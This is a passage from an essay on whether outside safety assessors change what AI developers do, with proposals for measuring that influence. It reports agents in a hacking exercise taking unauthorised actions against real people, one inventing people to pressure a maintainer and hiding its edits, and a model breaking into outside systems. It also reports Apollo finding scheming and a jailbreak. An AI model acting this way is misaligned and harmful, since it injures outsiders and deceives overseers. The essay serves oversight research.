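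Both accounts come from the companies, and neither shows how long their own staff would have taken to find the same flaws. However, OpenAI made its repair within a day, which suggests that it had only needed to know something was wrong. An outside tester can provide that information without any power to order changes.

The outcome for GPT-5.5 is less certain, because Britain's AI Security Institute found a jailbreak but could not verify the final safeguards. Outsiders can't be sure a developer has fixed a flaw properly until someone repeats the attack. Outside tests of internal monitoring at Anthropic and OpenAI have also found new vulnerabilities. Anthropic has since patched some of those in its own systems, according to a blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

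### When the institute's own test went wrong

An outside test can also cause an incident. In July 2026, the British institute AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. The institute had given the models internet access and switched off the developers' cybersecurity filters to measure the most that the models could do. In ten of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations.

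Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. These figures are a poor estimate of how often either model would misbehave, partly because later agents found and reused accounts that an earlier one had left behind. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press a maintainer to accept it. When someone challenged the code, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and the institute found no evidence of real-world harm.

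The institute stopped the tests within about an hour of a security alert on 28 July. It partly blamed its own arrangements for what happened. Nobody was watching the runs live, and in some of them a mistake in the instructions made the exercise appear to have no legitimate solution. The institute has since promised tighter limits on internet access, live monitoring and checks that each task is solvable. These measures change the assessor's practice, and the institute did not report any change that a developer made in response.

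The incident did give the developers new information. In September, Anthropic published an analysis of four break-ins that its models had committed during the company's own cybersecurity tests. It found no coordination between agents and no attempt to conceal evidence. The British runs, which Anthropic left for a separate analysis, included both coordination and attempts at concealment. Anthropic has also set requirements for partners that run unreleased models without cybersecurity safeguards, but it had several incidents to respond to and might have done this without the British one.

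Anyone estimating how much harm assessment prevents has to subtract the harm it causes. For about three days in July, a safety test put strangers on the internet at risk. The damage was slight partly because one software maintainer was careful.

### The break-in Anthropic had missed

Anthropic found one of those four break-ins while preparing to be investigated. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* explains that OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July of its models' part in the Hugging Face incident had prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and announced three incidents on 30 July.

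In August, while assembling transcripts for METR's investigation, Anthropic staff found a set that the first scan had missed. It contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abandon its task. Anthropic told the people affected and widened its search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated first pass selected 9.2 million of them for Claude to review. The wider search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

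The incident Anthropic found while gathering records for METR is good evidence that outside review can change what a developer knows. Anthropic had already looked and missed it, and did not want to find another one. METR did not discover anything itself, but gathering the records led Anthropic to notice that its scan had left some out. Anthropic was also studying the incidents in more depth at the time, so it might have found the transcripts anyway, but nobody can say when.

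The other changes Anthropic described owe less to METR's request. In July, the company had said the incidents were closer to operational failures, because its models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. In September, it said the models had tended to misread or ignore evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless. It attributed this revision to a longer and more thorough analysis. It also expanded its routine pre-release tests, adding a hacking exercise with no permitted solution among others, because its existing tests had given no warning of behaviour this serious.

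When METR reviewed the sabotage report in March, it had noticed some minor misbehaviour by Opus 4.6 that Anthropic's alignment tests had missed, and it suspected there was more. An early version of the same model had broken into outside systems in January, but this came to light only in August. METR's suspicion was reasonable, but it did not lead METR or Anthropic to discover the break-in at the time.

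### Has an assessor stopped a release?

OpenAI wrote in November 2025 that outside assessments had shaped its deployment decisions. Its examples include the review of gpt-oss and a panel of biology experts who judged how much a model would help a novice. In none of its examples did an assessor stop or delay a release.

In the May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, Anthropic reported that Apollo Research had tested an early version of the model and found that it schemed and deceived at very high rates. Apollo advised Anthropic not to deploy that version, even internally. Anthropic released a later version in which it said the problem was much smaller. But it also said that Apollo's findings largely matched what its own staff had seen, so it might have made the same improvements without Apollo. Apollo's advice may have strengthened the position of employees who already wanted to wait, but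 outsiders can't see whether it did.

If an outside assessor did stop a release, the public might not hear about it. OpenAI has published extracts from its contracts with outside testers. The contracts treat the outputs of unreleased models as confidential and require OpenAI's written approval before a tester publishes. If a tester's findings kept a model from being released, those terms would still apply, and the tester would need OpenAI's permission to explain why the model was held back.

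A developer could gain from announcing that it stopped or delayed a release because of an outside assessment, since this would show regulators and customers that the company listens. If such cases were common, at least some companies would probably have announced them. The lack of announcements is only weak evidence that these cases are uncommon, because disclosing a delay may also reveal an embarrassing flaw or a launch date.

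There is even less evidence on whether outside review reduces harm. Researchers in Gujarat could measure the factories' chimney emissions, but nobody has a comparable measure of catastrophic risk from AI. Anthropic measured one kind of dangerous behaviour in a simulation based on its incidents. Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. That is a large improvement if the simulation is a fair guide to behaviour elsewhere. Anthropic's best guess is that the improvement came from better training, and it does not attribute it to outside review.

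### Writing the decision down first

A developer could make it much easier to see what a review changed by recording its plans before the review starts. The record would include the release date, the planned safeguards, the developer's own risk rating and every relevant fault it already knew about. The developer could leave the record with somebody outside the company, or publish a hash of it, so that nobody could alter it unnoticed. After the review, anyone allowed to read the record could compare it with what the company did.

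METR already makes a similar comparison for documents by publishing one review of a risk report as it first received it and another that accounts for later changes. These reviews show readers that two criticisms of the February survey led to expected revisions and seven did not. A sealed plan would allow the same comparison for decisions.

METR has also suggested that developers should ideally publish their danger thresholds and not adjust them for each new model. If new tests make this impractical, a developer could give updated thresholds to the public or to outside reviewers before running the tests. If OpenAI had shared its thresholds with METR before the gpt-oss experiments, METR could have said whether the results were anywhere near them.

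A developer might game a sealed record by writing down a careless plan, so that the review appeared to have improved it. It might also list every fault it could imagine, so that no discovery would count as new. Internal emails and meeting minutes would help expose either trick. The record would still miss any changes the developer made earlier because it knew a review was coming.

### Public logs of advice and answers

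A log of recommendations would be easier to introduce. OpenAI's system card for gpt-oss already lists which recommendations the company implemented and which it did not. A more useful log would also record when the assessor raised each issue, whether the developer already knew about it, why the developer refused any request, and whether the assessor had checked the fix. Recording whether the developer already knew about an issue would help show what it would have done without the review.

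Turning such a log into a score would be misleading. OpenAI followed about half of METR's recommendations, but the missing danger thresholds mattered more than several of the smaller points it accepted. A developer could also raise its score by allowing only requests that were easy to satisfy, and an assessor could make such requests to look influential.

### Planting faults for assessors to find

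It helps to know how much assessors find before asking whether developers respond to their findings. Academics could partly test this by hiding abilities in open models for assessors to find. A developer could have a few trusted employees plant faults in copies of its own records, such as a missing survey answer counted as a "no", a log that contradicts a sentence in the risk report, or an alert closed without a stated reason. The assessor would know that some of the faults were planted, but not which ones or how many.

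Suppose the employees plant 20 faults and the assessor finds 12. That is a detection rate of 60%, but 20 faults are too few to measure the rate precisely. The method's true rate for such faults could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 36% to 81% (the 95% interval).

Suppose the assessor also finds six genuine faults in the same records. With a detection rate of 60%, there were probably about ten genuine faults, of which the assessor missed four. At the ends of the interval, the total would be about seven or 17, so the assessor could have missed from one to 11. Narrowing the interval to about ten percentage points either side of the estimate would take roughly 90 planted faults.

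The test would have to include records without faults too, because an assessor who objected to everything would find all 20. It would also cover only the kinds of faults that employees thought to plant. They might plant an error in a transcript, for example, but would be unlikely to think of a whole set of transcripts that the company had forgotten to scan.

The same exercise could measure how a developer responds. If the team that owns a record does not know that a fault is artificial, the organisers can see whether the team corrects it and how long that takes. They should use copies, because switching off a real bioweapons filter as a test would be indefensible.

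According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic accidentally ran its human feedback platforms without its blocking classifiers between May 2025 and April 2026. About 50,000 people had access to the models through those platforms. Anthropic disclosed the gap in its August risk report. Its February report had come out while the filters were still off, but METR reviewed only the section on automated research, not those on chemical and biological weapons. The episode therefore does not show whether METR would have caught the problem. Even a careful reader of those sections might have missed it without checking traffic records.

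### Choosing at random what to review

If a lottery decides which parts of a company's work an assessor examines, the company cannot steer the assessor towards its best work. A lottery also helps to show what would have happened without the review. The assessor examines a random half of the items, such as sections of a risk report, individual safeguards or months of monitoring logs, and examines the rest a year later. Because the two halves differ only by chance, the later half shows roughly how many corrections and repairs the developer makes by itself.

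Comparing reviewed safeguards with unreviewed ones can make review look useless even when it works. If an assessor finds a fault in one safeguard and the developer then checks all the others, both groups improve and the difference between them shrinks. Anthropic did something similar when one overlooked set of transcripts led it to search 481 million. A study could reduce this problem by randomly assigning review to separate products or teams, though news of the findings would still spread between them.

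Releases are harder to study because there are so few of them. If review would stop one release in ten, the chance that it stops none of the next 20 is 0.9²⁰, or about 12%. Somebody who saw 20 reviewed models released without interruption could therefore easily be wrong to conclude that the reviewers had no influence. The chance of seeing none stopped falls below 5% only after 29 releases. If review would stop one release in 50, the chance of seeing none stopped in 20 is 67%.

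These figures assume that each release is independent of the others, although the same few companies and assessors keep appearing. They also assume that the public hears about every stopped release. A comparison with unreviewed models would need even more data. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between stopping one release in ten and stopping none, a study would need about 75 reviewed and 75 unreviewed releases, which would probably take years to collect.

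Researchers would therefore learn faster by studying smaller, more frequent effects. They could count the safeguards a developer adds between its sealed plan and the release, or the days it takes to repair a reported flaw. Within a year or two, these measures could show whether a developer routinely acts on less demanding advice, though not whether it would cancel a valuable product because an assessor advised it.

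### Comparing one developer with another

Comparing developers that accept different amounts of outside review may not show whether review changes what they do. A company that invites METR into its offices was probably more cautious to begin with. If it repairs flaws faster than a company that keeps assessors out, its caution may explain both the invitation and the faster repairs.

A better test would compare each company with its own past. Embedded assessors started work at Anthropic and OpenAI at different times, and some competing developers have none. If repairs sped up at each company soon after its assessors arrived, but not at the others, that would be good evidence that the assessors contributed. A new law or a major incident in the same month could still make the result hard to interpret.

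A company with more assessors will probably report more incidents because more people are looking for them, so a rising count may be a good sign. Repair speed is a fairer measure than incident counts if every company starts with the same flaw. If a jailbreak works on several companies' models, researchers could report it to all of them on the same day, then repeat the attack on each model until it fails.

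Even this comparison would miss some of the influence companies have on one another. For example, a disclosure by OpenAI prompted Anthropic's search of its transcripts in July. A study that used Anthropic as the unaffected company for comparison would have lost that comparison within days.
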